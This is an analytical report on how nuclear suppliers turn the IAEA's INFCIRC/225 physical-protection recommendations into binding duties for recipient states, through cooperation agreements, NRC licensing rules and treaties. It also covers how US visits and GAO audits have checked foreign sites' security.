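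Theft and sabotage call for different tactics. It may be enough to contain thieves before they leave the site with the material, but the response force has to keep saboteurs from the target, or at least stop them before they complete the sabotage.

### Insiders and transport

The timing rule works best against an outside attacker who keeps going until the job is done. An insider is someone with authorized access to the site or to sensitive information about it, including contractors and some visitors. They might steal a few grams of nuclear material at a time over several weeks. Each theft may be over in minutes without setting off an alarm, so guards may have no single, continuous attack to interrupt.

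Protection therefore has to come from other measures, such as vetting, observation by colleagues and locks on equipment inside areas that staff may enter. Accounting for the material can reveal repeated losses that are each too small to notice. These measures can hinder ordinary work, and the IAEA guide warns that staff may find ways around security that makes their tasks difficult.

INFCIRC/225 covers theft and sabotage during transport in a separate chapter. A truck on a public road lacks the layers of fencing around a site, so more depends on the vehicle, the escorts and the secrecy of the route. Transport protection should also apply on site when Category I or II material moves between two protected areas.

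### Testing, and what a checker can conclude

Operators can estimate timelines for every plausible route into a site or simulate attacks on a computer, but neither method fully replaces exercises with real people, such as force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack tests the guards and the response force. For Category I material, INFCIRC/225 recommends performance testing that includes suitable exercises at least once a year. The IAEA guide recommends that regulators require the largest exercises at least every two to three years.

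How much a test or an inspection can establish depends on how the state writes its rules. A state can prescribe measures, such as a particular kind of barrier, or an outcome, which in practice means defeating the design basis threat. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) notes that INFCIRC/225 leaves this choice to each state.

Prescribed measures are easier to inspect, because an inspector can see whether a required barrier is there, and the state need not share threat information with the operator. But an operator can install every prescribed measure and still have a site that a competent gang could rob, and the state that prescribed the measures is responsible for that gap.

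Prescribing an outcome is closer to the real goal than prescribing measures, and it lets the operator make up for a weak wall with, for example, a fast response force. But both operator and regulator need considerable expertise, and judging whether the operator has achieved the outcome depends on test data and on a description of the attacker that few people are allowed to see. The guide also describes a mixed approach, in which the state prescribes outcomes for the most dangerous material and measures for the rest.

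For a supplier's official trying to judge a recipient's site, INFCIRC/225 is itself a mixture:

| Recommendation | What a checker would need | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently staffed central alarm station | A visit | Met or not met |
| Uninterruptible power for alarm equipment | A visit and a test | Met or not met |
| Yearly testing with exercises, for Category I | Records | Met or not met, though the records may flatter the site |
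| Vetting for unescorted access | The state's vetting rules | Debatable, because INFCIRC/225 does not specify how to vet |
| Sufficient guards or response forces | The design basis threat and test results | A matter of judgment |

The easiest items to check are mostly equipment and routines. It is harder to establish whether the site would stop an attack, and a foreign official may not have access to the design basis threat. The recommendations also allow equivalent measures, so a recipient can dispute even the easy items by arguing that it has met a recommendation in another way. A supplier can therefore easily identify a plainly bad site but will struggle to prove that a mediocre one falls short.

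### Revisions since 1972

A panel of experts wrote the IAEA's first recommendations in a 1972 booklet. The agency issued a revised version as INFCIRC/225 in 1975 and revised it again in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999. The 1977 edition, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, was mainly about theft, with some provisions on sabotage. In 1999 the IAEA added "and Nuclear Facilities" to the title.

Revision 5 followed in 2011. The IAEA's *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2024), the plan for the next edition, attributes Revision 5 partly to changes in terrorism and to doubts about relying on radiation to protect material from thieves. Bunn and colleagues say Revision 5 was the first to recommend protecting digital systems against cyberattack, guarding against insiders, giving priority to security culture (the habits and attitudes of staff), holding regular force-on-force exercises and sustaining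 protection over the long term.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) led the five-year effort that produced Revision 5 of the IAEA recommendations, according to NNSA's *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012). A leading supplier therefore did much to shape the standard that the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted as its reference point two years later.

Work toward Revision 6 has been slow. A review with more than 100 participants from over 60 countries began in 2019 and ended in 2020 with a recommendation for a "limited" revision. The IAEA's guidance committee approved the plan at the end of 2024, and drafting began in 2025. WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025) lists three related documents that the IAEA is revising at the same time.

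Under the IAEA schedule, drafting continues until February 2027, so a finished draft should not yet exist in late 2026. Governments would comment from July to October 2027, and the IAEA would publish the final version in the second quarter of 2029, 18 years after Revision 5.

The plan keeps the present structure of INFCIRC/225 and generally limits changes to individual sentences and paragraphs, partly because rewriting the text too freely could disrupt the many other rules that depend on it. According to the plan, binding international instruments and national laws cite the document, and Nuclear Suppliers Group members use it for their export requirement.

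### What the critics want changed

The strongest complaint about the recommendations concerns insiders. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) reports that insiders played a part in nearly every documented nuclear theft or sabotage whose details are known. In 2014 an insider, still unidentified, sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear power plant in Belgium. Investigators discovered that two employees with access to vital parts of the plant had earlier left to fight for terrorist groups in Syria. Belgium responded with more cameras and wider use of rules that require two or three people to be present.

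Revision 5 mentions insiders in several places but does not call for a full program against them. Bunn and colleagues point out that it recommends limiting unescorted access to trustworthy people but does not explain how to judge trustworthiness or why people need continued monitoring once they have access. NTI proposes adding a paragraph recommending that states establish, document and regularly review insider programs. This seems modest, since more than two dozen countries have already promised something similar.

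Lackner finds that "computer security" never appears in Revision 5 and that "cyber attack" appears in only two paragraphs. These cover systems for physical protection, safety and material accounting, but not the many other digital systems at a modern site. Lackner would add references to computer security throughout the text, because a separate chapter might make it look optional.

Drones are a problem for a design based on rings and fences because they can fly over the barriers meant to delay attackers. Revision 5 covers airborne and other long-distance attacks in general terms. Bunn and colleagues want countries to require protection against drones specifically. Lackner would rather not name particular technologies unless it is unavoidable, because nobody can predict which will matter most in five or ten years, and the new text has to last at least ten.

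Experts disagree about how much detail a shared standard should contain. Bunn and colleagues want more detail in INFCIRC/225. They want it to specify the minimum threat, call for tougher tests and recommend storing weapons-usable material in fewer places. They think Revision 5's definition of performance testing focuses too much on whether a system matches its design, and they want testers to try to defeat the system. Lackner replies, in effect, that all member states must agree to any change, and that countries would take longer to absorb an ambitious revision. NTI takes a middle position. It wants INFCIRC/225 to set clear outcomes and responsibilities, with technical methods in lower-level guides that the IAEA can update faster.

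The IAEA has published many lower-level guides. Between 2011 and the 2024 plan, it issued 29 new nuclear security publications and revised seven. Putting the detail in separate guides suits regulators, who can consult whichever one they need. It suits suppliers less well, because governments treat INFCIRC/225 as more authoritative and it is the text they cite in their agreements. If the detail is in a guide that the agreement does not mention, the recipient can treat it as advice.

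## How a recommendation becomes a binding duty

INFCIRC/225 and the supplier guidelines that refer to it are advisory. A recipient has a duty only once its own government accepts that duty, usually because a supplier's law makes acceptance a condition of the sale. This process takes several steps, which bind different parties.

### From the guidelines to a cooperation agreement

The United States put the requirement into law in 1978, the year the suppliers published their guidelines, through the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which amended the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Section 123 of the amended Act lists nine provisions that a nuclear cooperation agreement, or "123 agreement", must contain. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a US Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, summarizes all nine.

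Under the fifth provision, the partner guarantees adequate physical security for the nuclear material it receives. The guarantee also covers any plutonium, uranium-233 or enriched uranium that the partner uses in, or produces with, the supplied goods. If a country buys an American reactor and fuels it with enriched uranium from elsewhere, the guarantee covers both the fuel and the plutonium that forms in it.

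The eighth provision is stricter than the fifth because it lets the supplier approve or reject particular facilities. The partner may not store plutonium, uranium-233 or HEU subject to the agreement in any facility that the United States has not approved in advance.

The Act also requires safeguards to continue for as long as the partner has the goods, even if the agreement ends. The physical-security provision has no such wording, so the two governments have to specify in the agreement whether the physical-security guarantee also continues after the agreement ends.

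To drop any of the nine provisions, a president must first determine that keeping it would seriously harm US non-proliferation aims or endanger the common defense (Arms Control Association, 2026). Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. An agreement with all nine provisions needs no such vote and takes effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress blocks it.

A provision in section 123 is harder to trade away than one in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a 123 agreement that opens a path to uranium enrichment in Saudi Arabia but does not require the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access. The Arms Control Association, which is critical of the deal, points out that the guidelines make the protocol, or a suitable alternative such as a regional arrangement, a condition for enrichment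 sales. The administration could depart from the guidelines on its own authority, but it would have needed a vote in Congress to leave out the physical-security guarantee, which section 123 requires.

The agreement was still before Congress in early December 2026. Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported that two senators expected a vote within days on their resolution to block it. AGSI, in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), expected the agreement to take effect later that month.

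A government that already intends to guard its reactors gives up little by promising to do so. Physical protection does not seem to have held up the Saudi talks, which lasted more than a decade and stalled over the Additional Protocol and enrichment. The Philippines signed its 123 agreement in 2023, only a year after negotiations began. A State Department summary in Asia News Network's *Nuclear energy pact with PH the 'fastest' negotiated by US* lists physical protection among the criteria that both governments must uphold.

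Such a promise has limits, though, and cannot protect a plant from the host government itself. The Arms Control Association asks how the United States would secure an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia during a war, or if relations broke down and the Saudi government seized it.

### From the agreement to a shipment

A 123 agreement permits trade but does not approve any particular sale. To make a sale, the exporter generally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US civilian nuclear regulator. GAO reports that the NRC makes these licences conditional on the partner maintaining adequate physical security.

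The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Physical security standards* (10 CFR 110.44) give "adequate" a more definite meaning. Measures in the recipient country must provide protection "at least comparable" to the recommendations in the IAEA's INFCIRC/225. The regulation compares levels of protection rather than lists of equipment, so equivalent measures still count. It thus makes the recommendations a required minimum while keeping the flexibility the IAEA intended.

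The commission bases its judgment on a written assurance from the recipient's government that its measures meet the standard, and on information from visits, exchanges and other sources. The visits require the recipient's permission.

The commission judges the whole country rather than the site that will receive the goods. This saves it from investigating every reactor before every shipment, and it makes some sense because much of INFCIRC/225 concerns national laws and regulators. But a single verdict may cover both a well-guarded power station and a university reactor with a broken alarm. The verdict is subject to continuing review, so the commission can change it without renegotiating the agreement.

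An agreement may cover more countries than the verdict on physical protection does. GAO notes that the United States treats the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM) as a single partner, and that in 2011 none of its 27 member states had a bilateral agreement in force with the United States. The regulation still requires an assurance from the government of the receiving country.

Officials told GAO that the United States obtains written assurances before each transfer, through an exchange of diplomatic notes. The partner's government confirms that the terms of the cooperation agreement will apply to the new material. The agreement already binds that government, but the agreement may be decades old, and the buyer is often a power company or a university that never signed it. The note ties a particular shipment to the agreement and ensures that the current government knows what it has accepted.

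By the time the fuel arrives, several documents bear on how the site must guard it:

| Document | Whom it binds | Requirement on physical protection |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier guidelines | Nobody, legally | Levels consistent with INFCIRC/225 |
| Section 123 | The US government, when it negotiates | Obtain a guarantee of adequate security |
| Cooperation agreement | Both governments | Maintain adequate security |
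| 10 CFR 110.44 | The NRC, when it decides on a licence | Protection at least comparable to INFCIRC/225 |
| Written assurance | The recipient's government | Apply the agreement's terms to this shipment |
| Export licence | The American exporter | Ship only on the licence's terms |
| The site's operating licence | The operator | Follow the security plan its regulator approved |

Only the last of these, which comes from the recipient's own regulator, directly binds the people who employ the guards. The supplier has a promise from the recipient's government, which must then turn it into orders for a reactor operator. If that government has no working regulator, the American documents can all be complete without changing anything at the site. The Atomic Energy Act gives US officials no power to enforce the agreement through inspections once the goods are abroad, and the right it reserves to demand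 their return does not cover poor security.

### Australian and IAEA agreements

Australia, a large uranium exporter, names INFCIRC/225 in its uranium supply agreements. All of them require each party to apply it to all nuclear material the agreement covers, according to Everton, Bayer and Carlson (2010) in *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*. The three worked for the Australian government office that administers these agreements, and they note that American and Canadian agreements have similar provisions.

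Australia's physical-protection requirement stays with its uranium as customers enrich it and burn it in reactors. The requirement matters most once the uranium has become enriched fuel or plutonium in someone else's plant, because natural uranium is below Category III and needs only prudent management.

Australia also tracks where its conditions apply. GAO found that each year the country compares inventories with every partner and reports to its parliament on the location and use of all Australian nuclear material. NRC officials described Australia's reporting requirements as among the strictest.

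The Australia–United States agreement, updated in 2010, is a 123 agreement for the United States and a uranium supply agreement for Australia. Everton and colleagues quote its review clause, which makes the adequacy of physical security measures "subject to review and consultation by the Parties periodically". Either party can also call for a review if it thinks that "revised measures may be required to maintain adequate physical security". Most US agreements have a similar clause, but none gives the supplier a right to inspect the measures on site.

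The clause applies to both countries. According to US officials, only a few Australian facilities hold American nuclear material, while hundreds of American facilities hold Australian material, so the United States is mainly a recipient under this agreement. Reciprocity probably makes the condition easier to accept, since a supplier that demands too much will have to meet the same demands at home.

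When the IAEA helps a member state obtain a research reactor or its fuel, it signs a project and supply agreement with the recipient, and often with the supplying country too. These agreements typically commit the recipient to protection at least comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommends. The recipient then owes this duty to the IAEA as well, although the agency otherwise has no authority over how states guard their material.

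### A fixed or a moving standard

The supplier guidelines do not specify which edition of INFCIRC/225 applies, so each agreement must. If the agreement names one edition, the recipient knows exactly what it has accepted, but the standard becomes outdated. For example, an agreement tied to Revision 4, from 1999, would leave out the explicit mention of force-on-force exercises that Revision 5 added. If the agreement instead follows the document as amended, it stays current, but the recipient's duty can grow without the recipient signing anything new.

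A recipient that must follow the latest version of a standard could have to make expensive changes when the standard is revised. Spent fuel is an example. Revision 5 adds a qualification to a footnote that makes it more cautious about lowering the category of highly radioactive material, so some states might have to move such material back to a higher category. Everton and colleagues warn that this could require significant changes to a site's systems and infrastructure.

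INFCIRC/225 leaves the threat assessment to each state, and recipients can comment on drafts as IAEA members, which weakens the objection to a standard that can change. Still, commenting on a draft gives a recipient less control than ratifying a treaty. As a compromise, an agreement can apply a new revision only once both governments accept it, so the more cautious government determines how quickly revisions take effect.

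American licensing rules are ambiguous about which edition of INFCIRC/225 applies. 10 CFR 110.44 refers to the "current version" but then identifies it as Revision 5 of January 2011. Federal rules normally limit such a reference to the edition that the government approved, so the standard is in practice fixed until the NRC changes the regulation. The NRC last amended it in July 2014, about three and a half years after Revision 5 was published. The wording is the same in CustomsMobile's *Physical security standards*, a reprint checked for updates in February 2026. If the IAEA publishes Revision 6 in the second quarter of 2029 as planned, a similar delay would keep Revision 5 in the American rule until late 2032.

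In the preamble to the US-UK agreement, as published by the UK government (2018), the two countries affirm compliance with the main treaty on physical protection as amended in 2005, and with "subsequent amendments" that enter into force for both of them. The reference therefore covers later changes to the treaty, but only after each country has accepted them. INFCIRC/225 has no equivalent step because states do not ratify its revisions.

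A new edition could also be less useful to suppliers than the old one. INFCIRC/225 is older than the IAEA's current series of security guidance, in which "recommendations" are supposed to be fairly general and separate guides contain the detail. Everton and colleagues explain that the drafters kept the detail in Revision 5, although it did not quite fit the series, because so many supply agreements depended on it. They also considered what suppliers could do if a later revision dropped it:

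- Agreements could name the lower-level guides as well. But these may be too prescriptive to work as binding rules, and amending treaties is slow even when the changes are minor.
- The IAEA could keep INFCIRC/225 as a separate document outside the series. States might then have to prepare for a supplier's review under one standard and an IAEA peer review under another.
- Suppliers could accept a more general text and judge a recipient's overall system instead of its detailed measures. For Category I material, they could attach more detailed rules to the agreement.

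The last of these seems the most workable, since most civil sites never hold Category I material and only a few would need the extra negotiation. The IAEA plans to keep the document's present structure in Revision 6, so suppliers probably will not have to choose soon.

### Material supplied before 1978

A supplier has the most bargaining power before it ships. The United States has records of exports going back to 1950, but Congress did not require the physical-security guarantee until 1978, so American material could go abroad before then under agreements without it.

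The 1978 Act directed the president to try to renegotiate existing agreements, but partners did not have to agree. GAO reviewed the 27 agreements in force in 2011 and found that three, all negotiated before 1978, still did not require adequate physical security. Those partners may have guarded their material well, but if they did not, the United States could not say they had broken a promise in the agreement.

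The gap mainly concerns old material. The NRC's regulation calls for a written assurance on physical protection for each new shipment, whatever the cooperation agreement contains, so a recipient under an old agreement should still have to give one. That assurance does not automatically cover earlier shipments, such as fuel that arrived in 1970. A supplier could ask for a promise covering everything it has ever sent, but it has little to offer in return if the recipient no longer needs its fuel. Highly enriched uranium lasts so long that it can easily outlast the trading relationship.

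### The treaty route

States can also accept a duty to guard nuclear material by joining a treaty, with no supplier involved. The main treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980 and entered into force in 1987. Nilsson (2025) describes its scope in *Artificial Intelligence, Nuclear Security, and the International Legal Framework*. The convention's physical-protection duties apply only to international transport, because states regarded domestic security as their own business. Other articles apply more widely, and require parties to criminalise acts such as the theft of nuclear material and to cooperate when someone steals it.

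The original Convention covers reactor fuel during international transport to a recipient, but not in the recipient's storage, where it may spend years. Work to strengthen the Convention began in 1999. An expert group drew twelve principles from Revision 4 of INFCIRC/225, and the IAEA's board adopted them in September 2001. In 2005 the parties put the principles into an Amendment that covers domestic use, storage and transport, as well as sabotage.

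The Amendment was a second way of making the recommendations binding, but it was slow because two thirds of the parties to the Convention had to ratify it before it could take effect. By May 2010, according to Everton and colleagues, only 36 of the Convention's 143 parties had joined the Amendment. It entered into force in 2016. As of April 2025, Nilsson counts 165 parties to the Convention and 137 to the Amendment. The other 28 have accepted the treaty's protection duties for international transport but not for their own sites.

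The Amendment gives states twelve principles rather than detailed measures. Five concern responsibility. For example, the state must have laws and a competent authority, and the licence holder has the prime responsibility for protecting its site. The other seven concern the protection system: threat assessment, the graded approach, defence in depth, security culture, quality assurance, contingency plans and confidentiality.

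The Amendment fills several gaps in the supply conditions. It applies to material used for peaceful purposes whether the state imported or made it, and whenever it arrived. A recipient that never gave the United States a guarantee for fuel delivered in 1970 must still protect that fuel if it has joined the Amendment. The duty also continues when trade stops, and it binds suppliers as much as recipients. States that have not joined have a weaker duty under UN Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004, which binds every state and calls for effective physical protection without setting a level of protection.

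But the Amendment leaves much to each state. A party applies the principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", assesses its own threats and decides how much protection is enough. The treaty names no particular threat scenarios, sets no specific requirements for computer security and excludes nuclear material in military use. It gives neither the IAEA nor other parties a right to inspect. A supply agreement that names INFCIRC/225 is more demanding, because it gives the two governments a detailed text to judge a site against. A recipient could fall short of that text and still reasonably argue that it was complying with the treaty.

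## How recipients' protection has been checked

IAEA safeguards inspectors can enter a nuclear plant because its government has signed an agreement to let them in. The IAEA reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and that in 2024 it carried out more than 3,150 verification activities in the field, at over 1,380 facilities and other locations. The inspectors count and measure nuclear material. They do not test physical protection, such as storeroom alarms, and no outsider has a general right to do so.

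For its 2011 audit, GAO read all 27 US nuclear cooperation agreements then in force. None gave the United States a specific right to verify a partner's physical security, though arrangements with India and Japan came close. Under procedures agreed with India, US officials can make consultation visits to two plants for reprocessing US-obligated material (material that the United States supplied, or that a partner produced with American supplies). The 1988 agreement with Japan gives each side access to whatever it needs to account for the material if the IAEA fails to apply safeguards, but no right to inspect physical security.

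### Why states keep security to themselves

States regard physical protection as their own responsibility, partly because a government is a likely victim of theft and has its own reasons to prevent it. US and foreign officials made this argument to GAO, adding that a partner's interest in security is particularly strong because the material is on its own territory. But a government that wants good security can still do it badly or put off paying for it.

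Secrecy also makes protection hard to check. An inspector who learns which camera is broken could help a thief more directly than one who learns how much uranium a plant holds, though that is sensitive too. The NRC told GAO that the United States already restricts or classifies information on the quantity and form of HEU or separated plutonium at a particular facility. States also closely guard the design basis threat, since it can depend on intelligence that they do not share.

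Reciprocity gives the United States a reason not to seek a right of access. Most US agreements apply the same terms to both sides, so if US officials could inspect a Brazilian storeroom, Brazilian officials could probably inspect an American one. The NRC warned that the United States might have to share sensitive details about individual sites with dozens of countries, most of which are not authorized to have them.

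### A US visit from start to finish

A supplier without a right of access can still ask to visit. Since 1974, American teams have visited foreign sites that hold US-obligated material to judge whether the sites' protection meets INFCIRC/225. The Department of Energy (DOE), through NNSA, leads most of these physical protection visits. The State Department, the NRC and the national laboratories also send people, and a Defense Department agency began taking part in 1988.

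According to GAO, the agencies first choose a country and a site to visit, based mainly on the type, quantity and form of the material, and give priority to countries that hold Category I amounts of American HEU or plutonium. In 1987 the NRC recommended returning to those countries at least every five years, and the agencies adopted this as a goal. They may also visit a country because its stock is about to change, an export licence is pending or an earlier team found weaknesses.

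The State Department then asks the partner for permission, usually under the agreement's clause on review and consultation. The partner can refuse or suggest another time.

On arrival, the team discusses laws and regulations with the partner government, then tours the site to observe the protection measures. NNSA told GAO that the test is whether a site meets "the intent" of the recommendations in INFCIRC/225. That wording leaves room for a host to dispute the team's findings. In the early 2000s, a team found numerous problems at one research reactor, and the site supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation.

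The visit ends with a briefing for the partner government, which decides whether to invite the people who run the site. Officials in one country told GAO's auditors they had learned "quite a lot", but representatives of a site in another described their visit as a "tour" and said the Americans had left no written observations or recommendations. NNSA disputed this description of the April 2008 visit, saying the team had told the country's officials what it found. It acknowledged that teams had not always left a copy of their slides, and said they now did so routinely.

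Follow-up can be another full visit, but it is often less formal. Laboratory staff may return to help with improvements, or American officials stationed in the country may confirm that the site has made them. The agencies also use the results, along with threat assessments and other information, to judge security across the country, as the NRC's licensing rule permits.

The total number of visits is hard to establish. A slide in NNSA's *International Nuclear Security Program* (2012) gives over 170 visits in 48 countries since 1974, but the speaker's notes for the same slide give 130 visits in nearly 50 countries. One figure may be out of date, or the two may count visits differently. Either figure averages only three to five visits a year.

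### What the teams found

GAO conducted its audit from September 2010 to June 2011. The auditors reviewed the available visit records back to 1974 and compared them with records of American exports. They also interviewed officials and visited four foreign facilities. Their classified report came out in June 2011, and a public version followed in September.

The audit counted 55 visits from 1994 through 2010. Teams found that the site met the IAEA guidelines on 27 visits and did not meet them on 21. The other seven have no known result, either because the team could not assess the site or because the paperwork was missing. The pass rate depends on how one treats those seven:

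| Treatment of the seven unknown results | Passes | Visits counted | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 27 | 48 | 56% |
| Count them as failures | 27 | 55 | 49% |
| Count them as passes | 34 | 55 | 62% |

GAO's summary puts the rate at approximately 50 percent, which counts the unknown results as failures. Elsewhere GAO wrote that partners did not meet the guidelines in about half of the cases, which is a little high. The 21 known failures are 38 percent of all visits and 44 percent of those with a result. Even so, all of these governments with agreements negotiated since 1978 had promised adequate security, and a failure rate of around two in five is high for such a promise.

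These figures do not measure how well partners guarded US-obligated material in general, because the teams did not choose sites at random. They concentrated on research reactors with HEU, which may have been less secure than large power stations. They were also supposed to return to sites that had failed, and a site that failed twice counts twice. Both practices could make protection look worse than it was at the average site. But the partner had to agree to each visit in advance, so it had time to repair a fence or post extra guards, and the teams never saw some sites. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

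A verdict of "not met" also covers a wide range, from a missing backup system to a site with hardly any perimeter. At one site the team recommended fences, sensors between the fences, cameras to check the alarms, and vehicle barriers, which make up most of a protected area. The IAEA also revised the standard, INFCIRC/225, in 1999, partway through the period.

### How often the teams went, and went back

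In 13 of the 21 cases of failure, five years or more passed before a physical protection team returned. GAO explains seven of the other eight. A team returned within five years in only two of those seven. In three others, an American program removed the vulnerable material within five years, and the last two failures were too recent to judge.

NNSA objected that GAO had left out informal visits and the improvements sites made between formal visits, implying that nothing had happened in that time. This is a fair point about the sites' security. But if informal contacts were to substitute for formal revisits, the agencies needed to record what they learned from them, and they had no systematic process for monitoring improvements at sites that had failed.

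The agencies did worse on their goal of visiting countries with Category I material every five years. They met it for two of the 23 countries that GAO estimated had held such amounts of American material at some time between 1987 and 2010. If all 23 had held the material throughout, the goal would have required nearly five visits a year. The agencies averaged just over three from 1994 onward, and some of those were to other kinds of site. They had not calculated whether they were meeting the goal, and DOE officials pointed out that it was not a legal requirement.

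Physical protection teams had never visited 12 facilities that, according to export records, had received Category I amounts of HEU, or four others that still held Category I material and were going to keep it. DOE's Global Threat Reduction Initiative, which secures and removes vulnerable material, said protection at those four was adequate compared with other sites around the world. In three other countries, protection was unknown or no team had visited for decades. The United States had shipped their material before 1978, so those countries had not made the same promise about security.

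The supplier's right to approve storage sites for plutonium and HEU might have filled some of these gaps, but DOE and NRC officials said they had no list of such sites beyond those named in the agreement with one partner. GAO also found two cases where a storage area for this material fell short of the guidelines or was potentially vulnerable.

DOE officials proposed measuring success by thefts instead. They said nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when thieves took two rods of low-enriched fuel. That record is somewhat reassuring, but a badly guarded site can go decades without a theft if nobody tries, and a supplier with poor records might not hear of a loss. Officials also reported that the facility that lost the rods was still well below the guidelines in 1990.

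### Finding the material

The agencies have to know where the most dangerous material is before a team can visit it. In 1992 Congress gave the NRC 90 days to report on the location and use of all the HEU that the United States had exported. GAO analyzed the supporting documents and found that the agencies had verified the location of 1,160 of the estimated 17,500 kilograms still abroad in January 1993, or less than 7 percent.

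The remaining 16,340 kilograms were not necessarily missing. The NRC's estimates matched the partner's figures in 22 cases and differed in six, and in eight cases the partner did not reply in time. If the verified material was all in the 22 matching cases, those holdings averaged about 53 kilograms each, while the 14 unconfirmed holdings averaged more than a tonne. The 1993 report said that work on the differences was under way, but officials told GAO that no further report followed.

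The main American database records exports accurately, but it was not built to follow material after delivery. Fuel may go into a reactor, move to another site or pass through a reprocessing plant without the database changing. Its managers told GAO that nobody should use it to estimate current stocks abroad.

IAEA accounts do not solve the problem, because they do not record which supplier's conditions apply to which material. Suppose a plant holds 100 kilograms of enriched uranium, 60 under American conditions and 40 under Canadian ones. An inspector can confirm that all 100 kilograms are there, but cannot tell the United States which 60 are under its conditions. The IAEA also treats each country's figures as confidential and does not share them with other members without consent.

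Suppliers therefore have to keep their own accounts with each partner, usually by reconciling records once a year. Officials compare the two countries' records of transfers and stocks, allow for fuel that reactors have used up, and correct any errors. In 2011 the United States did this with only five partners, and compared records for individual facilities with only one of them. Its report for Japan was 69 pages long, while its report for EURATOM was a single page with a combined total for all the member states.

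Australia, which then exported about 13 percent of the world's uranium each year, reconciled its nuclear material accounts with every partner. Its annual report to parliament also gives legislators a chance to notice a gap in those accounts. American officials said that neither law nor policy required them to track US material abroad, so the difference between the two countries is largely one of policy.

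Australia's approach would still be harder for the United States to copy in full, because hundreds of American facilities hold Australian material and each might need its own figures. Reconciliation is also limited, because a supplier can learn from it that a partner has 40 kilograms of its HEU, and perhaps in which building, but not how well the material is protected.

### The agencies' case against inspection rights

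GAO recommended that new and renewed agreements give physical protection teams a right of access, and suggested that Congress require this if the State Department did not negotiate it. DOE, the NRC and the State Department all disagreed.

The NRC complained that GAO was criticizing agencies for not doing things that neither the law nor the agreements authorized or required. GAO accepted that the agencies had no such duty and said this was why it wanted new terms. The NRC and DOE also thought tracking material abroad would be expensive. Neither they nor GAO had done a cost analysis, although the database's managers said it could already hold the extra information.

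The State Department's commercial argument was stronger. A country that can buy from several suppliers has little reason to choose the one that insists on inspections. GAO noted that the department offered no evidence of lost sales, but the suppliers' common guidelines contain no right to inspect physical protection, so a supplier that demanded one would be acting alone. NNSA added that some countries might refuse to sign an agreement at all. The United States would then have no promise from them on physical protection, and fewer chances to visit or help.

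The department also said that partners had let teams into every site the teams had asked to see. If so, the main obstacle was that the agencies had not asked often enough, which a new legal right would not have fixed. GAO conceded that the statement might be technically correct, but pointed to the many sites that teams had visited only after long delays or not at all.

Teams admitted to a site may also be unable to see what they need to assess. GAO's review of the records found access problems in some high-income countries, and some of the seven unknown results arose because a team could not assess the site. At one facility with American Category I material, the auditors themselves could inspect the new fences but could not enter the building. Officials may also avoid requests they expect a partner to refuse, which a record of granted requests would not show.

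### What changed after 2011

GAO later recorded what the agencies had done about each of its seven recommendations:

| Recommendation | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|
| Establish an inventory of weapons-usable material abroad and reconcile it annually | Implemented: first HEU inventory in 2013; plutonium work under way by 2017 |
| Report by facility where annual reconciliations already exist | Not implemented |
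| Visit unvisited sites that hold Category I material | Implemented |
| Seek access rights in new and renewed agreements | Not implemented |
| Create a central record of material abroad | Not implemented |
| Set formal goals and a method for choosing sites | Implemented: method with four criteria, published in 2012 |
| Review performance against the goals | Implemented |

The agencies mostly accepted changes to their own planning and rejected those that required more from partners. In August 2015 the State Department said it had not sought access rights because it did not believe partners would agree to them. GAO checked the agreements that had come into force since its audit and found that none included access rights. Congress had also not acted by September 2016.

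The recommendation on visits is harder to assess because a second audit reached a less favorable result. In September 2015 GAO reported that 11 important sites, which together held more than 3,500 kilograms of American HEU, had not been visited in over 20 years. Four of the sites were in Category I and seven in Category II. They held 2,261 kilograms of unirradiated HEU, which is easier to steal, and 1,327 kilograms of irradiated HEU (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015, *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material*). A 2013 report had put American HEU abroad at more than 13,000 kilograms, so these 11 sites may have held around a quarter of it.

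GAO asked DOE to work with other agencies to request visits to Category I and II sites that nobody had visited for more than five years. DOE agreed, but Bradley and Tabirian report that DOE already considered the matter closed. GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented, explaining that teams had visited all Category I sites "to the extent practicable given access concerns" and that DOE had completed this work in fiscal year 2014.

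That explanation describes work finished before GAO published the 2015 finding, and it omits the Category II sites, which were seven of the 11. According to GAO's notes on the earlier audit, teams had visited "almost all" Category I sites when they had permission. The agencies could also meet a goal for countries without meeting one for sites, since a visit to one reactor counts as a visit to the country. The public record therefore does not establish whether anyone has since inspected the 11 sites, but it does suggest that access was a real constraint, despite the State Department's assurance in 2011.

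The 1994–2010 results appear to be the latest public tally of passes and failures. GAO's *Overseas Nuclear Material Security* (2023) reports that federal officials and outside experts still found inadequate physical security at some foreign facilities. It also reports that poor relations with the United States limited American work in some countries with security risks. Visits that need the host country's permission are likely to work least well in those countries.

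### Peer review through the IAEA

A state that wants an outside opinion can also ask the IAEA for a mission from its International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). The agency set up the service in 1995 and sent its first missions, to Bulgaria and Slovenia, in 1996.

The host formally requests a mission and then agrees its scope at a preparatory meeting. It can choose from five modules, which the IAEA's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security Through IPPAS Missions* (2025) lists as national regulation, nuclear facilities, transport, the security of other radioactive material, and computer security. The agency is developing a sixth on nuclear material accounting. The IAEA says it then assembles a team leader and at least three other experts from different countries for a mission of ten days to two weeks.

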